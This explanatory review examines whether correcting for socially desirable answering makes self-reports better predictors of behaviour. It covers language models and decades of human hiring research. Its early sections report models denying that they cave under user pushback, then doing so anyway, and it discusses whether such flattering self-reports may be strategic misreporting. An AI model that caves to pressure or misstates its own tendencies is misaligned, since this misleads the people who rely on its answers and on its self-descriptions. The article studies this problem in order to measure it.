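# Whether correcting for social desirability improves prediction of model behavior

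## Self-reports, desirable answers and the idea of correcting them

People tend to answer questions about themselves in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Since the 1950s, psychologists have built questionnaires to measure this tendency, and the obvious use for such a measure is to remove its effect from people's other answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also tend to give flattering answers to questionnaires about themselves. Researchers would like to use those answers to predict how a model will act in untested situations, which makes the same correction attractive. In people, it has seldom helped. *Impression management in daily life* (Uziel and Schmidt-Barad, 2023) cites workplace research in which the correction failed to improve predictions from personality scores.

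In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects. After each answer, a scripted user insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. Separately, they described this situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. It answered 0 for every subject. Its actual rate was above 0 and varied by subject, and the average behavior of other models predicted this variation moderately well. Across all twelve model configurations in the study, self-reports on this test were 8 percentage points too low on average.

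Stronger models make the same kind of mistake. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved correctly. Both models said the addition wouldn't change their answer, but GPT-5.5 then answered wrongly in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. This was a single problem picked as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how common the error is. Giving in to a user's pressure is fairly common, though. On the multi-turn benchmark in *FIGS* (2026), models did so on 33 percent of samples on average, with individual models between 14 and 46 percent.

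No known published study has used a questionnaire to measure models' tendency to give socially desirable answers, statistically removed its effect from their self-reports, and tested whether the corrected self-reports better predict what the models do. The available evidence comes from experiments that do part of this, or something close to it.

### What a self-report has to predict

A self-report here is an answer that a person or model gives about its own traits, values or likely behavior. The criterion is the measured conduct or outcome that the self-report is supposed to predict, such as the share of correct answers a model abandons when challenged. Predictive validity is the correlation between self-reports and the criterion, written *r*. It ranges from −1 to +1, where +1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

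How well a self-report predicts behavior depends on which behavior is chosen as the criterion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed scripted pushback about 760,000 times across eleven frontier models. Some scripts asserted the opposite verdict, and others only challenged the model's answer. The model rankings from the two kinds of script were almost unrelated, so a self-report about "caving under pressure" could be right about one kind of pressure and useless for the other. The study also distinguishes giving in from fixing a mistake, which a plain count of changed answers does not. In the earlier studies that *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews, the question "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80 percent of items, depending on the model and the phrasing.

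Measured conduct is also noisy. Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test had 20 questions per subject, and another 20 would give a somewhat different rate. Because of this noise, even a perfect predictor can't reach *r* = 1. The highest correlation it could reach is the noise ceiling, which Blandfort and Pawar estimate as the square root of the conduct measure's reliability, meaning the agreement between repeated measurements. A reliability of 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 0.71, and they discard any test where the reliability of a model's conduct is below 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 is a considerably better result when the ceiling is 0.5 than when it is 0.95.

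Socially desirable responding means giving answers that look good instead of accurate ones. *Use of Social Desirability Scales in Clinical Psychology* (Perinelli and Gremigni, 2016) explains that questionnaires make this possible because almost every item mixes a description with an evaluation. For example, "I change my answer when a user insists" describes both a behavior and a fault, and a respondent can react to either.

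A model may falsely report 0 percent because the truth looks bad, but it may also do so because it has no information about its own tendencies and falls back on what a good assistant is supposed to do. Removing the flattery helps only if the model has accurate information about itself. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making an honest admission easier, but they acknowledge that these could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

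### The desirability scales

A desirability scale is a questionnaire meant to measure how strongly a respondent favors socially desirable answers. The psychologist Allen Edwards built the first well-known one in the 1950s from items in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false test for psychiatric assessment. Many of these items concern symptoms, so a person who scores low may be candid or may be unwell.

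Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a replacement in 1960 with 33 items that have nothing to do with mental illness. Respondents mark statements such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone" as true or false. Hardly anybody can truthfully claim this. The scale counts how many such improbable virtues a respondent claims, because one claim might be true but someone who makes many is probably trying to look good. It became the most popular of more than a dozen social desirability scales.

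Delroy Paulhus then argued that the scales had been mixing two tendencies, and devised the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding in the 1980s to score them separately. Impression management is deliberately presenting an overly positive picture of oneself to other people; a typical item has the respondent claim never to swear. Self-deceptive enhancement is an overly positive picture that the respondent believes, as when someone claims never to regret a decision. According to Uziel and Schmidt-Barad, the usual advice was to control for impression management but not self-deception, because the biases that come with self-deception persist outside the questionnaire. This makes some sense, since someone who overrates their own judgment on a questionnaire may overrate it at work too, in which case the inflated answer helps predict how they behave there.

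None of this applies neatly to language models. Paulhus's split depends on what the respondent believes, which is hard to establish even in a person. Some of the virtues that are improbable in people are also not improbable in a model, since a chatbot can truthfully claim never to have dropped litter in the street.

### Three ways to correct

The statistical correction is the one these scales exist for. Every respondent completes both the self-report and the desirability scale. The analyst works out how much self-reports rise, on average, with each additional point of desirability, and adjusts each respondent accordingly:

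corrected self-report = self-report − *b* × (desirability score − average desirability score)

Here *b* is the rise in the self-report score per point of desirability. The correction lowers the scores of respondents who are above average on desirability and raises the scores of those below it. Removing the part of a score that another score can predict is called partialling. If partialling raises the self-report's correlation with the criterion, the desirability score was a suppressor, meaning that its presence in the self-report had been masking some of the self-report's predictive power.

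Another approach is to use a forced-choice format, in which the respondent picks between statements instead of rating each one. The test's designer pairs statements that look equally good or equally bad. A model that has to choose between "I explain things at too much length" and "I hedge too much" has no flattering option. Blandfort and Pawar used a related format in which the model reads two situations and names the one where it would be more likely to misbehave, so either answer admits about as much as the other.

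Rewording keeps the ordinary rating or percentage but makes an undesirable answer easier to give. The main rewording tested is the generic-subject question, which asks about capable AI agents in general instead of "you" in the same situation. Another uses slang and a reassurance that models do this sort of thing all the time. A third borrows the list experiment from survey research, in which the respondent says only how many behaviors on a list apply, not which ones. If answers to generic-subject questions predict a model's behavior better than its answers about itself, the reason is unclear. Its self-reports may have been skewed toward desirable answers, or it may just know more about AI systems in general than about itself.

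The statistical method needs no new answers from the model, but it can only use the information in the existing ones. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 for every subject, so no statistical correction can show where it is more likely to give in. A new format or wording could at least produce different answers.

### Level and order

Self-reports can be wrong in their level (how high they are on average) or their order (how they rank the models or situations). Blandfort and Pawar score level with the signed bias, which is the average of predicted minus measured rates, and score order separately with the correlation.

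The invented numbers below show why this matters for correction. Five models each report what percentage of their correct answers they would keep under pushback, and a test measures the percentage they actually keep. The models also complete a desirability scale.

| Model | Measured | Desirability score | Self-report | Self-report minus 15 | Desirability partialled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
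| A | 90 | 8 | 87 | 72 | 93 |
| B | 80 | 11 | 94 | 79 | 91 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 81 | 66 | 81 |
| D | 60 | 13 | 92 | 77 | 83 |
| E | 50 | 8 | 71 | 56 | 77 |
| Average | 70 | 10 | 85 | 70 | 85 |
| *r* with measured | | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

On average, the models overstate their steadiness by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from every report corrects the average but doesn't change the correlation between reports and behavior, because the gaps between models stay the same. Model D still appears to be one of the steadiest of the five, even though it is one of the least steady.

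Partialling does the reverse. In this example, each extra point of desirability goes with 3 extra points of self-report, so D, with a desirability score 3 above average, loses 9 points, while A, 2 below average, gains 6. The correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.93, but the average stays at 85, as wrong as before, because the points taken from some models go to others. Partialling alone therefore doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a model caves in 5 percent of cases or in 30.

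The example favors the method. Its desirability scores are almost unrelated to conduct (*r* = −0.15), so partialling them out removes mostly distortion. If the steadier models had also scored higher on the desirability scale because some of the virtues they claimed were real, partialling would have removed some of the information that made their self-reports predictive.

The paired situations from the previous section are an extreme case, because a series of choices between situation A and situation B yields only a ranking, with no percentages. This format may therefore improve the order, but it can't correct a level.

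### Which things the correlation ranks

Studies may measure the correlation between self-reports and behavior across different models, across situations for one model, or across personas and settings given to one model. A correction for social desirability could improve prediction in one of these cases but not in another.

Someone choosing between models wants to know how they rank. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared 25 models' descriptions of their own habits with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' writing. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters rated it well above average for guardedness. Contreras did not partial out a desirability scale, but the design would allow it. Each model would need one desirability score, and the analysis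 would then look like the table above. The correction could help only if models differ in how much they overstate their good qualities, because an equal overstatement by all 25 would shift their scores without changing their ranking. A modest improvement would also be hard to detect with so few models, since a correlation near zero across 25 models has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way.

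Someone who has already deployed a model can use a ranking of the situations where it is most likely to go wrong. Blandfort and Pawar compare situations in this way, using academic subjects as the situations in the pushback test. The textbook method fails here because it adjusts for a single overall desirability score per model. This shifts all of a model's reports equally, so the correlation between its reports and its behavior across situations stays the same. A correction at this level would need a separate measure for each situation of how bad an honest answer would look. Such a measure might be worth having, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models denied misbehavior more firmly when the question spelled out what was wrong with it. Distortion that varies like this between situations damages the ranking as well as the level of the reports.

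The remaining design keeps the model fixed and varies what surrounds it. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) ran each of eleven models under 27 combinations of sampling temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per model for each task. Another part of the study assigned personas to the models. They then tested whether the versions of a model that reported a stronger intention also acted on it. Each version could also fill in a desirability scale, so partialling out desirability is feasible, with more data points per model than Contreras had across all models. The study did not do this, although one of its robustness checks does remove variation in response style. It is less clear what such a correlation would mean, because a persona can shape both the questionnaire answers and the behavior, and because a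 self-report that stays in the conversation can influence what the model does next. In the pushback task, the link between self-report and behavior collapsed when Kocielnik and colleagues moved the two into separate conversations. A correction tested only within a shared conversation could therefore appear to work but be useless for predicting behavior in later conversations.

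## The statistics of correction: when removing desirability can help

Whether partialling out desirability improves a self-report's prediction of conduct depends on three correlations. Let x be the self-report, z the desirability score and y the measured conduct, with x and y scored so that higher numbers look better. For example, x could be how steady a model says it is under pushback, and y the share of correct answers it keeps. The predictive validity of the uncorrected self-report is r_xy. The correlation r_xz measures how closely self-reports follow the desirability score, and r_yz measures how well the desirability score predicts conduct by itself. Although r_yz is easy to overlook, it determines the result in most of the cases below.

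### Deriving the corrected correlation

Put all three variables in standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows only a respondent's desirability score would then predict a self-report of r_xz × z. Partialling subtracts this prediction and keeps the remainder, called the residual:

residual = x − r_xz·z

The residual's covariance with conduct is r_xy − r_xz·r_yz, which is the original correlation minus the part that desirability accounts for. The residual also varies less than the self-report did. Its variance is 1 − r_xz², where the self-report's was 1. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of conduct is still 1, so:

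corrected validity = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √(1 − r_xz²)

Statisticians call the correlation between corrected self-reports and conduct semipartial, because the correction removes desirability only from the self-reports. A full partial correlation also removes it from conduct. That makes it the wrong measure here, since a developer wants to know how often a model gives in, without any adjustment for its questionnaire style.

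The division always raises the result, because the denominator is below 1. The subtraction lowers it whenever respondents with high desirability scores also behave better. If r_xy is 0.20, r_xz is 0.30 and r_yz is 0, nothing is subtracted and the corrected validity is 0.20 / 0.954, or 0.21. This is the ideal case for the method, because desirability scores are unrelated to conduct, and the gain is only 0.01. If r_yz is 0.10 instead, the numerator drops to 0.17 and the corrected validity to 0.18. A correlation too weak to see in a scatterplot is therefore enough to turn the gain of 0.01 into a loss of about 0.02.

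When r_xy and r_xz are both positive, correction raises validity only if

r_yz < r_xy × (1 − √(1 − r_xz²)) / r_xz

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.03. For modest values of r_xz, it is close to half of r_xy × r_xz. A negative r_yz helps even more, because subtracting a negative product increases the result. The five invented models in the previous section had r_xz = 0.68 and r_yz = −0.15, so the formula raises their validity from 0.58 to 0.93.

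Even when the desirability score is uncorrelated with behavior (r_yz = 0), correcting for it improves validity substantially only if the score correlates strongly with the self-report. Raising validity by 10% requires an r_xz of 0.42, and doubling it requires 0.87.

### Suppression and the K correction

A variable unrelated to conduct can still help predict it by removing error from another predictor. The weight of a person's clothes has almost nothing to do with their health, but subtracting it from their clothed weight gives a better indicator of health. Correcting for a desirability score is supposed to improve prediction in the same way.

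Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Does Response Distortion Statistically Affect the Relations Between Self-Report Psychopathy Measures*, call this classical suppression when the third variable correlates strongly with the predictor and negligibly with the criterion. In net suppression, the third variable also correlates with the criterion, but less strongly than with the predictor. Its correlation with the criterion must stay within the limit given in the previous paragraphs for the corrected score to predict better than the raw one.

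They also distinguish suppression from moderation, in which a third variable changes how strongly the predictor and the criterion are related. If self-reports predicted conduct in candid models but not in self-flattering ones, desirability would be a moderator. Subtracting points from the self-flattering models' scores wouldn't make their reports informative, so it would make more sense to give those reports less weight or ignore them.

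The historical model for correcting a questionnaire with a suppressor is the K scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), the psychiatric test from which Edwards later took his desirability items. Paul Meehl developed the scale for his doctoral dissertation (*A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered*, 2005) and published it with Starke Hathaway in 1946. When *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960) surveyed earlier work on distorted answers, it cited Meehl and Hathaway's study for statistical correction of "faking good" and "faking bad".

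The MMPI's K scale measures defensiveness. The clinical scales largely count the symptoms that a respondent admits to, so a defensive patient scores too low. The K correction therefore adds points, whereas partialling desirability out of a flattering self-report would subtract them. The correction adds all of the K score to some clinical scales, a fraction to others and nothing to the rest. For each scale, the test's developers chose the fraction that best separated diagnosed patients from other people.

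Partialling has no such step. Its multiplier depends only on the relation between self-reports and desirability scores, so the analyst removes the same amount whether or not the removal helps. A weight chosen in Meehl and Hathaway's way can shrink to zero when the desirability score is of no use. The modern equivalent is a regression that predicts conduct from the self-report and the desirability score together. In the example where partialling lowered validity from 0.20 to 0.18, a regression would reach about 0.204, because it also uses the desirability score's own relation to conduct. But it then no longer tests whether the corrected self-report predicts better. With a couple of dozen models, the fitted weights would also partly reflect chance.

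A larger regression weight does not necessarily mean that a corrected score predicts better. Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* works through a case in which two predictors correlate 0.40 and 0.20 with an outcome and 0.60 with each other. The stronger predictor's standardized regression weight is 0.44, above its original correlation, and the weaker one's is negative. But the semipartial formula gives 0.28 / 0.8, or 0.35, so the stronger predictor does worse than before once the other is partialled out. The regression weight rises whenever r_yz, the weaker predictor's correlation with the outcome, is below r_xy × r_xz, here 0.24, whereas the corrected score improves only if r_yz is below 0.13. A study could therefore report that self-reports had a larger coefficient "controlling for desirability" without having shown that corrected self-reports predict anything better.

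### When the self-report is mostly desirability

The correlation between self-report and desirability score was modest in the earlier example, but it may be much larger for language models. Suppose r_xz is 0.91, a value taken from research on models' questionnaire profiles (covered in a later section), and r_xy is only 0.09. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The table compares this case with the earlier example for several values of r_yz.

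| Desirability's correlation with conduct (r_yz) | Corrected validity if r_xy = 0.20 and r_xz = 0.30 | Corrected validity if r_xy = 0.09 and r_xz = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

When self-reports overlap heavily with desirability, correction can improve prediction far more, but the result also depends far more on how desirability relates to conduct. If the two are unrelated, correction more than doubles the validity, from 0.09 to 0.22. As r_yz rises from −0.10 to 0.10, however, the corrected validity falls from 0.44 to 0, and a sample of 25 models, the number Contreras tested, is far too small to distinguish those two values of r_yz. So for models, one can't infer from a high r_xz alone that correction would help, even though a high r_xz makes correction look most necessary.

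Random error makes this worse. In a self-report with a reliability of 0.95, error makes up 5 percent of the variance, and in a desirability scale with a reliability of 0.90 it makes up 10 percent. Partialling subtracts r_xz × z from the self-report and thereby brings some of the desirability scale's error into the corrected score. The self-report's own error stays where it was. If the two errors are independent, they add up, while the total variance shrinks to 1 − r_xz²:

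reliability of the residual = 1 − [(1 − r_xx) + r_xz²·(1 − r_zz)] / (1 − r_xz²)

Here r_xx and r_zz are the reliabilities of the self-report and the desirability scale. At r_xz = 0.30, error makes up 0.059 of the remaining variance of 0.91, so the residual's reliability is about 0.94, nearly as high as the original self-report's. At r_xz = 0.91, error makes up 0.133 of the remaining 0.172, so the reliability falls to about 0.23, even though both questionnaires were very reliable. Only about 4 percent of the self-report's original variance remains as something other than error.

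A score with a reliability of 0.23 can't correlate above about 0.48 with any measure of conduct, however accurate. For the corrected validity to reach the 0.22 in the table, the error-free part of the residual would have to correlate about 0.46 with measured conduct. That is possible, but a lot to expect from what remains of a self-report whose raw correlation with conduct was 0.09.

The assumption that the two questionnaires' errors are independent matters a good deal. If a model answers both under the same prompt, the prompt may add the same chance error to both scores, and subtracting one score from the other would then cancel part of the error. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the residual's reliability at r_xz = 0.91 would be about 0.60 instead of 0.23. Researchers can check the residual's reliability directly by giving both questionnaires twice, computing the corrected scores for each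 round, and correlating the two sets of scores.

Even a reliable residual can be hard to interpret, because once the shared variance is removed, it is difficult to know what the remaining score measures. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, consider this the most important and least appreciated danger of the technique, and they illustrate it with measures of psychopathy and aggression from 696 prison inmates. If a model claims that it stands firm under pushback, the residual means roughly "claims more firmness than models with this desirability score usually do". This may reflect actual firmness, but it may equally reflect a tendency to endorse the question's particular wording, or training text in which assistants stand their ground. Researchers can tell these apart only by comparing the score with the model's conduct, so they can't treat a corrected score as the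 honest answer just because they have removed the variance shared with desirability.

### How much distortion it takes to damage validity

Correcting for social desirability can at most restore the accuracy that desirable responding removed, so its benefit depends on how much desirable responding it takes to make predictions worse. Earlier studies of personality questionnaires disagreed about this, with some finding small effects on predictive validity and others large ones. *Socially desirable responding and its elusive effects on the validity of personality* (Paunonen and LeBel, 2012) addressed the question with Monte Carlo simulation. In this kind of simulation, researchers generate artificial respondents with known true trait scores, distort the scores by a chosen amount, and measure how the correlation with a criterion changes.

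Paunonen and LeBel simulated answers on a scale from 1 to 9 by adding random error and a desirability bias to each respondent's true score. The bias rose linearly with the true score. Even a bias of one standard deviation, which they regarded as large, had only a small effect on predictive validity.

This account of the settings comes from a critique, *Examining the range of variations in self-presentation bias using Monte-Carlo simulation*, which objects that the simulation left out individual differences in bias. The objection seems right and explains much of the result. If two respondents with the same true score always receive the same bias, and the bias rises steadily with the true score, then the distorted scores are a shifted and stretched copy of the true ones, with the same correlation to conduct. Apart from random error, validity could suffer only at the ends of the 9-point scale,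 where scores cannot be inflated further. Yet desirability scales exist because psychologists think some people distort more than others.

Suppose a trait would correlate 0.30 with conduct if everyone answered accurately, but answers also contain a bias unrelated to both the trait and the conduct. Let s be the standard deviation of this bias across respondents, in units of the trait's standard deviation. On a scale with no upper limit and no other error, validity (the correlation between scores and conduct) becomes 0.30 / √(1 + s²). The average bias has no effect, as with the five invented models. Validity falls to 0.27 when s = 0.5 and to 0.21 when s = 1. It halves only when the bias varies about 1.7 times as much across respondents as the trait itself.

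The critique proposes drawing each respondent's bias from a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, so that everyone inflates their answers, most by a little and a few by a lot. If the full bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the inflation has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, and the formula gives a validity of 0.26. The loss is larger than an equal shift would cause, but not dramatic. The critique also considers a bias that stays large for respondents with high true scores, so that their answers pile up at the top of the scale, and it compares the simulated distributions with those of real participants on each of the Big Five personality dimensions.

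Distortion may also be limited to some respondents. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that 32 percent of job applicants in the United States exaggerate their good points. If each of them added one standard deviation and nobody else added anything, s would be 0.47, and validity would drop from 0.30 to 0.27. *Faking and the validity of conscientiousness* (Komar, Brown and colleagues, 2008) simulated how well conscientiousness scores predict supervisors' ratings of job performance under 4,500 combinations of conditions, including how much people fake, how many of them do it and how unevenly. That is a better template for language models than a simulation with one fixed rule for the bias, since nobody yet knows how unevenly the bias affects models.

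Correction can recover only the validity that distortion has removed. Where distortion has lowered validity from 0.30 to 0.27, a perfect correction gains 0.03, which most studies are too small to detect. Where it has lowered validity to 0.21, a desirability scale that measured the bias exactly would restore the full 0.30, and one that measured it with a reliability of 0.70 would raise validity to about 0.26. We can't tell which of these cases applies to models from the average exaggeration that Blandfort and Pawar found.

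### Why partialling can't rescue a constant answer

Real answer scales have limits, and distortion pushes answers towards them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* describes the main effects of faking on personality scores as a higher average and a smaller standard deviation. In the extreme case, where every model says that it gives in to pushback 0 percent of the time, the standard deviation of the self-reports is 0. Their correlations with desirability and with conduct are then undefined, because computing them would mean dividing by 0. The multiplier *b* in the correction is 0, because self-reports don't rise or fall with desirability, so the correction leaves every answer at 0.

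An analyst might try to get around this by taking *b* from another question on which the models gave varied answers. Suppose that on that question, each extra point of desirability went with 2 percentage points less admitted caving, and that the average desirability score is 10. Two models both answer 0 percent, one with a desirability score of 8 and the other with a score of 13. The correction turns their answers into −4 and 6 percent. A negative percentage is impossible, and the 6 is no better founded, because the whole difference between the two models comes from the desirability scale. If the corrected scores predicted conduct, that would show that the desirability scale predicts conduct, not that the self-reports do.

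The same thing happens on a smaller scale when only some of the models give the same answer. Suppose 15 of 25 models answer 0 and the other 10 give figures between 1 and 20 percent. That is enough variation for the software to compute a correction. But among the 15, the corrected ranking depends only on desirability, and the model that describes itself most flatteringly comes out as most likely to cave. Three of these models might have true rates of 2, 15 and 40 percent, but because they all answered 0, a straight-line adjustment can't recover the differences. Researchers should therefore check how many answers are at the end of the scale before trying any correction.

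## Human studies of whether partialling raises prediction

Most direct tests of partialling come from research on hiring. Employers give applicants personality questionnaires to predict who will do the job well, but applicants can usually guess which answers look good. Researchers can compare the scores of those hired with their later job performance.

### Tests against job performance

*Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss, 1996) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis to test whether desirability predicts job performance, acts as a suppressor, or acts as a mediator, meaning that personality affects performance through whatever the desirability scale measures. Desirability neither predicted job performance nor mediated the effect of personality on it, and it was of no practical use as a suppressor. Removing it from scores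 on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience) left their validity intact. This is also evidence against the view that personality tests predict performance only because self-flattering people do well at work. If that were true, removing desirability should have lowered the tests' validity.

Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) quote pooled correlations for desirability scores in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*. The scores were almost uncorrelated with job performance (0.01), task performance (0.00) and counterproductive behavior (−0.03), but correlated 0.19 with performance in training.

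Desirability scores that correlate only 0.01 with performance are close to the ideal case for partialling, but the gain still depends on how closely they correlate with self-reports. Among the job applicants whom Rosse and colleagues tested, impression management correlated 0.43 on average with the subscales of conscientiousness. Conscientiousness typically correlates about 0.15 with job performance, according to earlier meta-analyses that Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022) cite in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*. With these values, the formula from the previous section raises validity from 0.15 to 0.16. A study would need roughly 12,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Finding no gain is therefore weak evidence that people answered honestly, because we should expect the same result from a desirability scale that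 works as intended but overlaps only moderately with the self-reports.

Pooled results can also mix good tests with poor ones. Barrick and Mount (1996), in *Effects of Impression Management and Self-Deception on the Predictive Validity of Personality*, ran one of the better tests. They used personality scores from two samples of real applicants for long-haul trucking jobs (147 and 139 people) to predict supervisors' ratings and whether the driver later quit. Conscientiousness correlated 0.41 and 0.39 with the ratings, and −0.26 with quitting in both samples. Emotional stability correlated 0.23 and 0.27 with the ratings, and −0.23 and −0.21 with quitting. Barrick and Mount then used structural equation models, which estimate the links among several variables at once, to test how distortion had affected these relations. Applicants had distorted their answers on both traits, through both impression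 management and self-deception, but neither form of distortion had weakened the predictions.

Quitting is a valuable criterion because it doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion. But with about 140 drivers per sample, a correlation of −0.26 has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Barrick and Mount's separation of self-deception from impression management also bears on a common objection to the other null results. Michels (2004), in *Self-Deception, Impression Management, and Motivating Contexts*, points out that the evidence against correction came from desirability scales that produce a single score. Rosse and colleagues make the same complaint about the meta-analysis by Ones and colleagues, since removing self-deception along with impression management may discard useful information and hide a gain. The objection is reasonable, but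 it doesn't seem to explain the null results, because Li and Bagger's 2006 meta-analysis of studies that used Paulhus's inventory found that removing either kind of distortion left the validity of personality scores essentially unchanged.

### Other uses of bias indicators

Clinics, courts and disability assessors use bias indicators too. In *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance* (2010), McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues looked for every study that had tested whether such an indicator acted as a suppressor or a moderator of another measure's validity. They found only 41, although psychologists had been arguing about response bias for a century. In personality assessment and workplace research, there were enough studies to conclude that the case for using the indicators was weak. There were too few studies of emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic assessment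 to conclude anything. A small number of studies gave some evidence that careless or random answering reduces validity.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the indicators may be poor, the criteria may be inadequate, or the base rate of bias may be extreme, meaning that almost everyone distorts their answers or almost no one does. A correction may then have few differences between respondents to remove.

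Morey disputes this review in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, arguing that considerable data support the bias indicators in the Personality Assessment Inventory, a clinical questionnaire that Morey developed, and that the existing research does show moderation. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) mention further evidence for this view, namely that some scales react predictably when researchers tell people to "fake good" or "fake bad", and that such faking can come with weaker correlations between the questionnaire and its criterion.

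These replies support using the scales to detect distortion more than they support partialling. A scale may correctly show that a group of people exaggerated and still give the wrong adjustment for each person in it. Morey's argument also concerns moderation, which subtracting points doesn't address.

### Same validity, different people hired

Christiansen, Goffin, Johnston and Rothstein (1994) studied the correction of scores on the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire. According to Rosse and colleagues, they found that correction did not affect validity but did affect who was hired, especially when the employer would take fewer than half of the applicants.

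The two findings are compatible because validity describes the whole sample, whereas hiring depends on the top of the list. When self-reports correlate 0.43 with desirability, corrected and uncorrected scores still correlate 0.90 with each other. If the scores are normally distributed, however, a little over a third of the people in the top 5 percent lose their places after the correction. This matters a great deal to the applicants, but the employer should gain almost nothing, because the corrected scores predict performance hardly any better than the uncorrected ones.

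Watrin and colleagues give an extreme example. If 3 of 100 applicants get the top three scores by faking and there are three vacancies, everyone hired has an invalid score, even though the other 97 applicants answered honestly.

Rosse and colleagues gave a personality inventory and Paulhus's impression management scale to 197 job applicants and 73 current employees at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. The applicants were seeking jobs such as housekeeper and front desk clerk. The employees knew that management wouldn't see their individual answers. Applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than employees on impression management, and 13 percent of the applicants with complete data scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average, which Rosse and colleagues called extreme.

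They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, and again after subtracting each person's impression management score. This is a cruder adjustment than partialling, which estimates from the data how much to subtract. The table shows how many people with extreme scores the firm would have hired from each list.

| Share of applicants hired | People hired | Extreme scorers, original ranking | Extreme scorers, adjusted ranking |
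|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| 30% | 49 | 16 | 11 |
| 50% | 81 | 19 | 17 |

At the strictest cutoff, three of the eight people on the original list dropped off, close to the "little over a third" expected from the bell curves. The applicant who ranked first after the adjustment had ranked 14th before it. These numbers are small, and Rosse and colleagues attributed the weak effect at 10 percent to chance.

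The fall in extreme scorers is also partly automatic, since subtracting the impression management score lowers the result for anyone who scored high on it. Rosse and colleagues had no data on job performance. Their study shows that the adjustment changes who ranks at the top, but not that the new top scorers are better at the job or even that they are more honest.

Other evidence suggests that selecting on corrected scores often picks the wrong people. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) cites 1999 work by Ellingson, Sackett and Hough in which the usual statistical adjustments failed to remove intentional distortion. *The impact of correlations for faking on the validity of noncognitive measures* (Schmitt and Oswald, 2006) reports that corrections generally bring the average score close to that of honest respondents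 but are not effective for individuals, who are still ranked in the wrong order. Unlike partialling within a single group, a correction can lower the average in this way if it measures each applicant's desirability against that of honest respondents.

Schmitt and Oswald also simulated what an employer would gain from acting on a faking score. The simulated employer rejected the 5, 15 or 30 percent of applicants with the highest faking scores and replaced them with the next people on the list. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of 2,304 combinations of conditions, varying the sample size, the test's validity, the share of applicants hired, and the faking score's correlations with both the test and performance. When those correlations had typical values, rejecting suspected fakers made very little difference to the average performance of the people hired. The test's validity accounted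 for 59 percent of the variation in performance, and the share hired for another 23 percent.

A rough calculation shows why the gain is so small. Suppose the test has a validity of 0.20, the employer hires the top 10 percent, and faking scores are unrelated to test scores. The people hired will perform about 0.35 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the employer first rejects the 15 percent with the highest faking scores, it has to go further down the list. The figure then falls to about 0.34 if faking is unrelated to performance, or rises to about 0.36 if faking correlates −0.10 with performance. Schmitt and Oswald also assumed that the faking score was perfectly accurate, so a real employer should expect an even smaller gain.

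Rosse and colleagues argue against judging a test by its validity across the whole sample. If distortion is concentrated among the highest scorers, a test can keep its overall correlation with performance but have almost no validity among those scorers, who are the people most likely to be hired. They support this with simulations rather than performance records, but the point also applies to language models. A developer who chooses the model with the best self-report out of 25 is like an employer filling one vacancy, and the choice favors models with inflated self-reports. Studies meant to inform such choices should report whether correction improves selection at the top as well as whether it raises the correlation.

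### Applicants, employees and supervisors' ratings

Many studies of personality and job performance test incumbents, people who already have the job. They have little reason to fake, so a correction can hardly improve their scores. In four decades of research on conscientiousness and job performance, Watrin and colleagues found that only about 12 percent of the studies tested real applicants and later measured their performance. The average correlation was 0.18 in 92 samples of incumbents and 0.14 in 10 samples of applicants, but the difference could not be distinguished from zero.

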